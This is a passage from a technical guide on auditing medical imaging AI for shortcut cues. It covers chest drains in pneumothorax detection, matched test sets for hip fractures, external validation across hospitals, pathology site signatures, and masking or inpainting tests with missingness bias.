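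Severity produces gaps like this in real models. In the same paper, a hip fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, even though subtlety is not a shortcut.

We can check whether size explains the drain results by measuring it. *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* introduced a collection of X-rays from patients lying on their backs, annotated for size and drains. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) report CheXNet's results on 6,258 such X-rays. They measured size as the widest distance between the lung and the chest wall. Pneumothoraces over 2 cm made up about 27% of the cases with a drain and about 30% of those without, so the two groups did not have the lopsided mix of sizes in the invented example.

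They also had 627 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax. CheXNet could barely distinguish these from X-rays with a pneumothorax and no drain. The AUROC was 0.593 for pneumothoraces under 1 cm, 0.483 for 1 to 2 cm, and 0.550 for the largest, with an interval of 0.495 to 0.605 for the last. When pneumothoraces with a drain were compared with patients who had neither, the AUROC was between 0.801 and 0.875. The constant-bonus model produced a similar pattern. Differences in pneumothorax size cannot explain it, since each comparison stays within one size band.

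In a separate set of 563 emergency X-rays without any tubes, three radiology trainees together reached an AUROC of 0.964 for pneumothorax, while CheXNet reached 0.719. Those patients were upright, which makes the X-rays easier to read, but the large gap on the same images suggests that CheXNet does poorly for reasons other than pneumothoraces without a drain being hard to see.

Rueckel and colleagues examined whether cases with a drain are easier to detect by running several models on the same X-rays from this hospital. They had trained one of their own, Algorithm 1, on public data in which fewer than half of the pneumothorax cases had the pneumothorax outlined. A later version, Algorithm 2, had outlines for all of them. Algorithm 1 had an AUROC of 0.601 for cases without a drain and 0.767 for cases with one, while Algorithm 2 had 0.831 and 0.892. If drained cases were easier for any model,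 the gap should have been similar for both, but it shrank from 17 points to 6. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because a model that already does well on undrained cases has less room to do better on drained ones. The versions also differed in where their training images came from. Even so, the smaller gap fits a model that depends less on drains.

### Matching and weighting

Comparing cases within a size band is the simplest way to reduce $B$. To get one number for all bands, the auditor averages the differences:

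$$G=\sum_s q_s\left(p_{s,\text{drain}}-p_{s,\text{no drain}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is a stratum, such as "large", and $p_{s,\text{drain}}$ and $p_{s,\text{no drain}}$ are the model's sensitivities in that stratum with and without a drain. The weight she gives the stratum is $q_s$, and the weights add up to 1. In the invented example both differences are zero, so $G$ is zero whatever the weights.

Matching makes the two groups comparable by selecting images. Suppose the example has 100 cases with a drain and 100 without. The auditor can pair 30 large drained cases with the 30 large undrained ones, and the 10 small drained cases with 10 small undrained ones. Three-quarters of the cases in each group are then large, and the sensitivity is 86% in both. The drawback is that she discards 120 of the 200 images.

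Weighting keeps all the images but gives some more weight than others. Let $e(s)$ be the share of cases in stratum $s$ that have a drain. Each drained case gets the weight $1/e(s)$ and each undrained case $1/(1-e(s))$. Of the 120 large cases, 90 have a drain, so $e$ is 0.75 and each of the 90 counts as 1.33 cases. Of the 80 small cases, 10 have a drain, so $e$ is 0.125 and each of the 10 counts as 8 cases. After weighting, the drained and undrained groups each represent 120 large and 80 small cases, and the sensitivity is 81% in both. This differs from the 86% found by matching because the two methods describe different mixes of patients.

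Both repairs require every stratum to contain inputs with and without the cue. If doctors drain every large pneumothorax, there are no large undrained cases for comparison, and $1/(1-e(s))$ requires dividing by zero. The auditor can leave such strata out, but her result won't cover them, and they may be the ones where the drain matters most. A stratum with only a few images of one kind is nearly as bad. In the example, 10 small drained cases stand in for 80, so a single unusual X-ray among them shifts the result noticeably. Finer strata make the problem worse. Five features with three levels each give 243 combinations, far too many for the 36 X-rays in the auditor's most important cell.

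Unmeasured differences are a more serious problem. Two patients with a 2 cm pneumothorax, one drained and one not, may differ in their other tubes, in the machine that took the X-ray and in how ill they are. Matching on pneumothorax size balances these differences only to the extent that they correlate with size. An auditor can match on more features, but not on those nobody recorded, and she can't tell from the matched data whether she has left out an important one.

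An auditor who is still choosing test images can balance them from the start. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) balances its comparison of demographic groups by sampling the same grid of findings and labels for each group. It also repeats its main result on X-rays where a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, because public collections include images labeled positive that were taken after treatment, when a drain may be the only visible sign left.

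Adjusting for overlapping features can also change which one looks responsible for a model's errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined errors on mammograms, adjusting for overlap between patient groups and image features. After the adjustment, distorted breast tissue still raised the risk of a missed abnormality, but neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with misses. Olesen and colleagues used balancing to explain why pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women. On CheXpert X-rays sampled without balancing, the AUROCs for the two sexes differed significantly. When the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant. They attribute most of the original gap to drains but note that the patients' other illnesses might also have contributed. The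 result doesn't prove that the models perform equally well for men and women, but it suggests that a gap between them can come from a cue that has nothing to do with sex.

### A matched test set for hip fractures

In the drain example, matching makes patients with and without the cue alike in other respects. Matching can also make patients with and without the disease alike in the suspected cues. This removes the association between cue and label from the test set, so any accuracy that depended on it should disappear.

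Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then fitted a simple classifier to those numbers. The classifier detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Similar classifiers could also predict many other variables from the image, including the scanner model (1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Hospital variables like these predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image.

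To test how much the fracture classifier relied on them, the researchers built four smaller test sets. Each contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without. For the matched sets, they went through the fracture X-rays one by one and paired each with the most similar remaining X-ray without a fracture, using a measure that combines differences across several types of variables.

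| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also on weight for height, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also on hospital variables such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

The last figure has an interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier did no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had predicted fractures indirectly, through traces of these variables in the image. One strength of the design is that the fractures are the same in every row, so their severity can't explain the fall.

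The X-rays without fractures did change, and the matched ones may have been harder to classify for legitimate reasons. A frail patient who has just fallen may have thin bones or old injuries that resemble a fracture. This could explain a lower AUROC, but it less naturally explains one near 0.5, which gives no sign that the classifier could recognise a fracture at all. The classifier may have had little chance to learn, because the training set had only 572 X-rays with fractures, and the researchers took the labels from written reports and shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels.

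They repeated the exercise on a hip fracture model from Adelaide, and its AUROC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched set, so matching doesn't lower every model's performance. The Adelaide developers had about twice as many training images, cropped each one to the hip joint and kept far more detail. But the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was also easier to pass.

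The New York result covers a group of variables together, including the scanner and the department, so it doesn't show which of them the classifier relied on or where their traces appear in the image. The matching also uses data from one hospital, whereas moving a model to another hospital changes many such variables at once.

### Searching for gaps automatically

Sorting by hand limits an auditor to a few suspected cues. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the comparison for multimodal models, language models that also accept pictures. They asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a fire hydrant. For each object, the language model GPT-4 proposed 32 things that often appear alongside it, such as a road. The researchers filtered out unsuitable proposals, then used an object detector to score every picture for the presence of each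 remaining candidate. They compared the models' answers on the 50 or 100 highest-scoring pictures with those on an equal number of the lowest-scoring ones. They asked each question in three wordings, averaged the answers, and kept the candidate with the largest gap between the two groups.

They ran the search on five fairly small models. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of pictures with the selected cue and 67.6% of those without it. When the object was absent, the model still reported it in 11.2% of pictures with the cue and 1.4% of those without it. The other models showed gaps in the same directions. People agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present 93% of the time on COCO.

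Keeping only the largest gap among the candidate cues inflates the measured effect. Suppose a model recognises an object in 95% of pictures, whatever else they contain. With 50 pictures in each group, the gap for one candidate has a standard error of about 4.4 points, and the largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 8 points even if no cue had an effect. Hosseini and colleagues report an average gap of 6.7 points for the model Qwen2-VL on a set of ImageNet classes. Chance probably contributes less to their result than to this example, because many objects are recognised almost every time, which leaves less room for variation, and because they found that their gaps stood out from a random baseline. But the reported gaps are still somewhat inflated. Choosing the cue on half of the pictures and measuring its gap on the other half would remove this inflation.

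Even an accurately measured gap is a correlation. Hosseini and colleagues treat a large recognition gap as a sign that the model depends on the cue, but a hydrant on a street may be bigger, better lit and less hidden than one in a warehouse. The object's visibility is a possible confounder here, as the size of the pneumothorax was earlier, and the search does not match images on it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which reuses the search, refers more cautiously to the cue with the strongest "spurious association".

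The false alarms are more convincing evidence, because a hydrant's size or lighting can't explain them when the picture has no hydrant. However, some labels may be missing. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because these often appear unlabelled in COCO pictures. Other unlabelled objects would also tend to appear with the things they usually accompany, so some of the false alarms may be correct answers.

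They got around this for three models by deleting the patches of the picture that contained the object before the model processed them, which ensured that the object was gone. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still claimed to see the object in 35.3% of pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without. However, false alarms rose in both groups, probably because pictures with holes are unlike anything in the training data, and a hole in the shape of a hydrant may reveal that a hydrant was there. The comparison is also still between different pictures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cue.

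### Reading a gap, and reading its absence

If CheXNet misses more pneumothoraces in patients without a chest drain, a hospital has reason to worry whatever the cause, because those patients are often the ones nobody has treated yet. How strongly this gap in sensitivity supports the claim that the model relies on the drain depends on how well the auditor can rule out severity and other differences between the patients as the cause.

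More false alarms on inputs that have the cue but not the class are stronger evidence. They suggest that the model responds to the cue or to something that accompanies it, and matching inputs on the likely companions rules out some of these explanations. But if patients with a drain always have another tube as well, real X-rays can't separate the effects of the two, because no stratum contains a drain alone. The results of Rudolph and colleagues leave little doubt that CheXNet responds to something that comes with treatment. This is most plausibly the drain itself, but the stratified comparison doesn't prove it.

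If there is no gap, the model may be ignoring the cue, there may be too few images, or $R$ and $B$ may cancel out. They can cancel out with drains because a working drain lets the air out and makes the pneumothorax smaller. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drain raises a model's sensitivity by 10 points, from 85% to 95% for large pneumothoraces and from 50% to 60% for small ones. If 30% of the drained cases and 60% of the undrained ones are large, overall sensitivity is 70.5% with a drain and 71% without. An auditor who looked only at the overall figures would conclude that the model doesn't rely on drains, but she would find the 10-point difference if she compared large and small pneumothoraces separately.

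## Testing at other sites

An external test runs the finished model on data from an institution that supplied no training data. Within one hospital, a chest drain is hard to separate from the things that come with it, because the same staff treat every patient by the same habits, but another hospital may have different habits. If a cue accompanies the label only because of how the training hospital works, a model that relies on the cue should do worse at a hospital where the cue and the label aren't linked.

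This inference holds only if the cue-label association is weaker at the new hospital and no other difference between the hospitals explains the drop in performance. Auditors often check neither condition.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from three American sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied ChestX-ray14, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396 X-rays, and a network of hospitals in Indiana supplied 3,807. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained networks of CheXNet's design on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both. They tested them only on X-rays held out of training, and these are the AUROCs:

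| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Their declines in Indiana could have been due to chance, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The interval for the Mount Sinai model there runs from 0.674 to 0.838, so a serious decline is still possible.

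The largest fall, from 0.931 to 0.815 for the model trained on both, is easy to misread. This model did no worse in Indiana than at NIH or Mount Sinai taken separately. It reached 0.931 only on the mixed test set, where most comparisons put a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A model can win those comparisons by recognising the hospital. If it ranks images by a yes-or-no cue and nothing else, its AUROC is

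$$A_{\text{cue}}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{p_1-p_0}{2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of positive cases with the cue and $p_0$ the share of negative cases with it. Here the cue is "comes from Mount Sinai". That was true of roughly 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the mixed set and 20% of the others, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they sorted the X-rays by hospital and ignored the images altogether.

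They also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right helped a lot, but the network didn't need them. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

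Training at a single hospital wouldn't remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

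### Changing how much the hospital reveals

A network that can identify the hospital may not rely on it to predict pneumonia. To test reliance, Zech and colleagues varied the association between hospital and pneumonia in the training data. They trained a model on each of five cohorts, all with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The values in the "hospital alone" column are calculated from the pneumonia rates using the formula above.

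| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The scores at the training hospitals are strong evidence that the models relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. The scores rose as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia. Unfamiliar scanners can't explain the rise, since the X-rays came from the same two hospitals throughout.

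The declines in Indiana are less certain because the intervals overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the most lopsided Mount Sinai cohort and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. A lopsided cohort also takes nearly all its pneumonia cases from one hospital, so a model trained on it might recognise pneumonia less well elsewhere simply because it had less variety to learn from.

### Other reasons for a drop

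A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital without having relied on any shortcut. *Causality matters in medical imaging*, a 2019 paper on the causes of such losses, distinguishes changes in the population, how common a disease is, how it manifests, how the hospital acquires images and how people label them. The table adds overfitting, where a model fits peculiarities of individual training images.

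| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Disease mix | All Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department | Re-evaluate on patients matched for severity, age and department |
| Labelling rules | Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility | Have the same readers relabel a sample from both hospitals by one rule |
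| Scanners | Machines from different makers produce different contrast | Image the same patient or slide on both machines and compare the scores |
| Image processing | One department inverts its colours, or compresses its files more | Put the home images through the new hospital's processing and run the model again |
| Ordinary overfitting | The model does well only on images it trained on | Test on new patients from the home hospital, where the score should already be low |

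Zech and colleagues had already checked for overfitting, because even their internal scores came from held-out X-rays. The scanner check is more practical for tissue samples than for patients, since a laboratory can scan a glass slide twice without exposing anyone to radiation. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends paired rescans for separating what a model encodes from what it relies on.

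Some measures fall at a new site just because the disease is rarer there. At a threshold that caught 95% of cases, 48% of the patients whom the Mount Sinai model flagged at Mount Sinai had pneumonia, compared with 1.4% at NIH. Even if the model had distinguished sick from healthy patients as well at NIH as at Mount Sinai, the NIH figure would have been about 2%. An auditor who compared these percentages could mistake the effect of a rarer disease for a shortcut that had stopped working. The AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many patients are sick.

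Researchers have tried to estimate statistically how much each cause contributes to a drop in performance. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using scans from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. Labelling differences accounted for most of the loss when the annotators changed, and differences in image acquisition accounted for most of it when the centre changed. The estimates varied widely, at 7.4% ± 8.9% of the overlap score for labelling and 6.5% ± 9.1% for acquisition.

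*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applied a similar method to tumour detectors at five hospitals and attributed most of the drop in performance to changes in the images rather than in the relation between image and label. This doesn't settle whether the detectors used a shortcut, because a stain that no longer accompanies tumours and a stain absent from the training data are both changes in the images.

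Differences between hospitals can also hide a drop in performance. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels might score higher at a hospital where a doctor had picked out clear examples. That gain could offset the drop caused by a shortcut that stopped working.

### Cues that travel

A metal token of a certain shape may be used at only one hospital, but doctors everywhere use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on the drains can do well at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model could generalise well and still fail in an emergency department, where patients haven't had a drain inserted yet.

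The drain results of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues in the last section show how this could happen. Their CheXpert models lost little performance on the NIH images when every pneumothorax case had a drain, but did far worse there when none had one. An external test set of mostly treated patients would have concealed the weakness.

Good performance at another site rules out reliance on a cue only if the cue is not associated with the label there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a shortcut may work on both internal and external data.

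### Making the test about one cue

Before testing the model at other hospitals, the auditor can label a sample from each candidate and tabulate cue against class, as she did for her own data. She then looks for a hospital where the association is absent or, better, reversed.

She can also predict how large the drop should be. Let $q$ be the share of patients with a pneumothorax who have a drain, and let $s_{\text{drain}}$ and $s_{\text{no drain}}$ be the model's sensitivities at home with and without one. If the model relies on drains and nothing else changes, its sensitivity should fall by

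$$(q_{\text{home}}-q_{\text{new}})\,(s_{\text{drain}}-s_{\text{no drain}})$$

The invented model described earlier used only the size of the pneumothorax. It detected 91.5% of cases with a drain, 70.5% of those without and, with half the cases drained, 81% overall. A second hospital might drain only 10% of its cases, even though they are just as large. If drains caused the 21-point gap, sensitivity there should fall by 0.4 × 21 = 8.4 points, to 72.6%. Because this model uses only size, its sensitivity would stay at 81%.

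The second hospital is useful because its doctors have different rules about when to drain, which breaks the link between drains and size. If it had drained fewer patients because their pneumothoraces were smaller, both explanations would have predicted a fall. The auditor should therefore measure size in a sample from each hospital. She also needs enough cases, because the 95% interval around 81% extends almost 8 points in each direction with 100 cases and about 4 with 400.

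A third hospital can serve as a control if it differs from the home hospital in scanners, software and patients as much as the second hospital does, but drains the same share of its cases as the home hospital. If sensitivity there is 77%, moving the model lowers sensitivity by about 4 points for reasons other than drains. The auditor should then expect a sensitivity of about 69% at the second hospital, where few cases have drains, if the model relies on drains, and about 77% if it doesn't. No two hospitals differ in only one respect, so it would be better to test several of each kind.

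False alarms offer a more direct test at sites where the association is reversed. Surgeons also use chest drains after heart operations, so a cardiac unit may have many patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. In the last section's example, the model falsely flagged 25% of such patients and 5% of patients with neither. At the home site, where 2% of patients without a pneumothorax had drains, the overall false-alarm rate is therefore 5.4%. In a unit where 30% of patients without a pneumothorax had drains, it should be 11%.

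Another option is to compare different models at the same outside hospital. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) studies view position, which is whether the X-rays pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually get the front-to-back view, so the view can help predict the diagnosis. The researchers trained one pneumonia classifier in the ordinary way and another so that its predictions would not depend on the view. The second did better on data from outside hospitals. Both were tested with the same scanners and labels, so those alone can't explain the difference, although the special training may have reduced reliance on more than the view.

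### Site signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories prepare, stain and scan these slices differently, which gives each site's images a recognisable signature. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals, is a standard source of training data for models that analyse such slides.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital a TCGA slide came from. Across six kinds of cancer, the average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients probably explain little of the site signature. Standard methods of evening out the slides' colours removed only a little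 of the signature, and the AUROC stayed above 0.85.

Howard and colleagues next asked how much the signature inflates published results. In cross-validation, researchers divide a dataset into parts, called folds, and test a model on each fold after training it on the others. They usually divide patients without regard to hospital, so slides from one hospital end up in both training and testing. The team compared this with preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all of a hospital's slides in the same fold. An optimisation program assigned hospitals to folds so that each fold had a similar mix of outcomes.

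One study compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that kept hospitals apart, so that no hospital's data was in both the training and test sets. Across 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, keeping hospitals apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Ordinary cross-validation had suggested that 56 of the 58 were predictable. With hospitals kept apart, 51 of those 56 had lower scores and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUROC for predicting the ancestry of breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about what guessing would give, and the AUROC for RHOA mutations in head and neck cancers fell from 0.733 to 0.470. Some of the mutations are rare, so chance may have contributed to the drops.

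Unfamiliar stains could also lower a model's scores at a new hospital. But the stains were new for every characteristic, and scores hardly changed for several that have a visible basis in the tissue, including the two main types of breast cancer and the tumour's hormone receptor status. These characteristics serve roughly the same purpose as the control hospital in the drain example. They aren't a perfect control, because a faint sign of a mutation may be easier to lose under a new stain than the shape of a tumour. Howard and colleagues add that keeping hospitals apart can erase a real biological association if it occurs at only one of them.

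They also looked at a hospital where the usual association fails for some patients. The University of Chicago was the only site where most breast cancer patients had African ancestry. If a model had learned to link Chicago's stain with African ancestry, it should mislabel Chicago's patients of European ancestry. Models trained with Chicago slides made this mistake significantly more often than models trained without them. This result matches a specific prediction, but the comparison used small pieces of slides from 20 patients, only three of whom had European ancestry.

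### Pathology foundation models

Since then, developers have built pathology foundation models, large networks trained on huge sets of unlabelled tissue images. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, and other researchers train small classifiers on those numbers. The hospital signatures persist despite the more varied training data.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five centres. With the model Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. They also traced individual errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common label among the training patches most like it, so one can look up which patches caused a mistake. For the two cancer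 types with data from all five centres, a fifth of those patches should come from the misclassified patch's own centre if centres make no difference. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found weaknesses of this kind in all 20 models they tested. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the numbers the models produced with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labeled a malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

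The cleanest evidence about reliance comes from *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026), whose design is close to Zech and colleagues' cohorts. The study used slides from two hospitals at a time and varied how strongly diagnosis was associated with hospital in the training data, from no association to each diagnosis coming from a single hospital. The test slides stayed the same and had no such association. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy generally fell as the training association grew stronger. Both hospitals appeared in training, so unfamiliar equipment can't explain the fall. Two models, CONCH and KEEP, held up well on one breast cancer dataset, so a strong association doesn't make every model rely on the shortcut. A standard statistical correction for hospital differences lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 configurations.

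Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared this kind of test with one at unseen hospitals. For each image, they measured the average distance $d_{\text{tissue}}$ to the five most similar images of the same tissue class from other hospitals. They also measured the distance $d_{\text{hospital}}$ to the five most similar images of another class from the same hospital. Their margin is

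$$\frac{d_{\text{hospital}}-d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}}+d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

The margin is positive when tissue matters more than hospital. On a set of lymph node images, the typical image had a negative margin in 7 of 20 models. Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlations on three datasets were 0.88 to 0.93 when the test images came from hospitals in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from unseen hospitals. The researchers expected the weaker correlations, because accuracy lost at an unseen hospital reflects both use of the shortcut and the difficulty of working at a new site.

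### The claim an external test supports

An external test by itself is evidence only of how well the model performs on the patients tested at that hospital. If the model scores lower there than at its original site, that is reason enough not to install it at the new hospital. But neither a drop nor a stable score shows whether the model relies on drains, tokens or any other specific cue.

If an auditor chose the hospital for its cue-label association, predicted the drop and found no similar drop at a control hospital, she could attribute the drop to drains or to something that comes and goes with them, such as another tube.

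## Removing the cue by masking, cropping or inpainting

If every patient with a chest drain also has a second tube, the auditor can't separate the two by choosing X-rays from other hospitals, but can do so by editing an image. The auditor takes an X-ray that shows both, covers only the drain and compares the model's scores for the two versions. The patient, the scanner and the second tube are the same in both, so they can't explain a change in the score. However, the edited X-ray isn't a real one, and the model may be reacting to the edit itself rather than to the drain's absence.

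### The paired change

The auditor starts with X-rays that people have labelled as showing a drain, and marks the drain's pixels in each. Outlining by hand is slow, so researchers often automate part of it. To remove coloured stickers from photographs of skin lesions, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, split each photograph into small regions, grouped the regions by colour and labelled the groups by eye. The procedure found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99.0% of its detections were correct. If half a drain is still visible, the score may not change even if the model relies on the drain.

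The auditor then replaces the marked pixels with something else, runs the model on both versions and subtracts:

$$d_i=f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\text{removed}})$$

The average of these differences, $\bar d$, estimates reliance, using the edited picture in place of the missing one. *Hide and Seek* takes the same average over the 50 pictures that best match a concept. It then divides this average by the standard deviation of the differences, which helps rank concepts but no longer shows how far the score moved.

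With $n$ pictures and a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. If covering the drain lowers the model's predicted probability of pneumothorax by an average of 0.30 over 100 X-rays, and $s$ is 0.25, the interval is 0.25 to 0.35. Comparing each X-ray with its own covered version helps because differences between patients cancel out.

The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Probabilities are easy to read, but they compress changes near 0 and 1. Falls from 0.99 to 0.95 and from 0.60 to 0.56 are both 0.04 in probability, but in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the first is 1.65 and the second is only 0.16. Log-odds reveal reliance better in a very confident model, but they also magnify changes too small to matter to a doctor, such as one from 0.001 to 0.0001. Counting changed decisions shows the practical effect but can miss reliance, as it did in the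 toy model of the horse and the tag. The auditor should choose her main scale before the test and count decisions that change in each direction separately.

### What else the edit changes

Something has to go where the drain was, and every option alters more than the cue.

| Edit | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Fill with one colour | Adds a shape with sharp edges and hides whatever lay behind the cue |
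| Blur | Leaves the cue's position and rough shape |
| Fill with pixels drawn at random from the picture | Keeps the overall brightness but replaces texture with noise |
| Fill with neighbouring texture or a copied patch | Can break or duplicate structures such as ribs, and leaves seams |
| Inpaint with a trained model | Can invent objects, or redraw the cue |
| Crop | Removes everything else at that edge, and enlarges the remainder if the model needs a fixed size |

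Filling a region with a plain colour can also fail to remove the cue. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that filling with a dataset's average colour hardly changes pixels that were already close to it. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each region with its own average colour hid less from the model than using any single colour throughout. For tissue images, *IBO* (2024) describes filling with pixels drawn at random from the same image as more realistic than blackening or blurring, though it can still leave artefacts.

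Inpainting looks best to a human, which can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Object-level Scene Deocclusion* (2024) describes an inpainting model asked to fill in the part of an album hidden behind a teddy bear. The model could draw more bear instead, and when the entire bear was masked, it could put a new object in its place. On an X-ray, an invented lung edge would be much harder to spot than an invented object in a photograph. Newer diffusion models produce more convincing fills, but they have the same weakness.

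*Hide and Seek* tries seven fills on each picture and keeps the one whose effect best matches the concept, as judged by a separate model that links pictures to text. Because the choice doesn't depend on the audited model, it avoids the inflation that Hosseini and colleagues' search introduced by keeping only the largest gap. An auditor can also avoid this inflation by picking two very different fills in advance and reporting both.

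### Blank regions that change the answer

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of covering regions that don't matter. Blanked regions tend to push a model towards particular answers, which they call missingness bias.

The study compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, ViT-S, both trained on ImageNet. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and needs a value for every pixel. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, so one can remove a square by deleting its token and running the model on the rest.

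Jain and colleagues removed 16 by 16 pixel squares from 10,000 pictures, blacking out the squares for the ResNet and deleting the corresponding tokens for the transformer. With half of each picture removed, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was covered, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to what was still visible. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

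Other plain colours did about as much damage as black. Blurring did less damage, but people could still roughly tell what was in a fully blurred picture. Very large squares also did less damage, which is mildly reassuring for the drain test, where the auditor covers one connected area of the X-ray rather than dozens of scattered squares.

Using a transformer doesn't solve the problem if the auditor blacks out pixels instead of deleting tokens. In Jain and colleagues' tests, blacking out pixels made the transformer less stable, though still better than the ResNet. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a worse case in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their transformer correctly detected a tumour on a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. The drift towards "healthy" persisted when they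 avoided covering the centre, where the tumour was most likely to be. This drift can mislead an auditor, because she also expects the disease score to fall when she removes a cue that the model relies on.

One remedy, retraining the model on pictures with missing squares, made the ResNet much more stable, but it produces a different model that may not have the original's shortcuts. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its output. They replace the class scores $z$ with $Wz+b$, choosing the matrix $W$ and constant $b$ so that the corrected answers on masked inputs match the model's answers on the originals. By their measure, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did. An auditor would have to fit the correction on control edits only. If she included pictures with the drain covered, she would be fitting the correction to undo the change she was trying to measure.

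### Control edits and a comparison model

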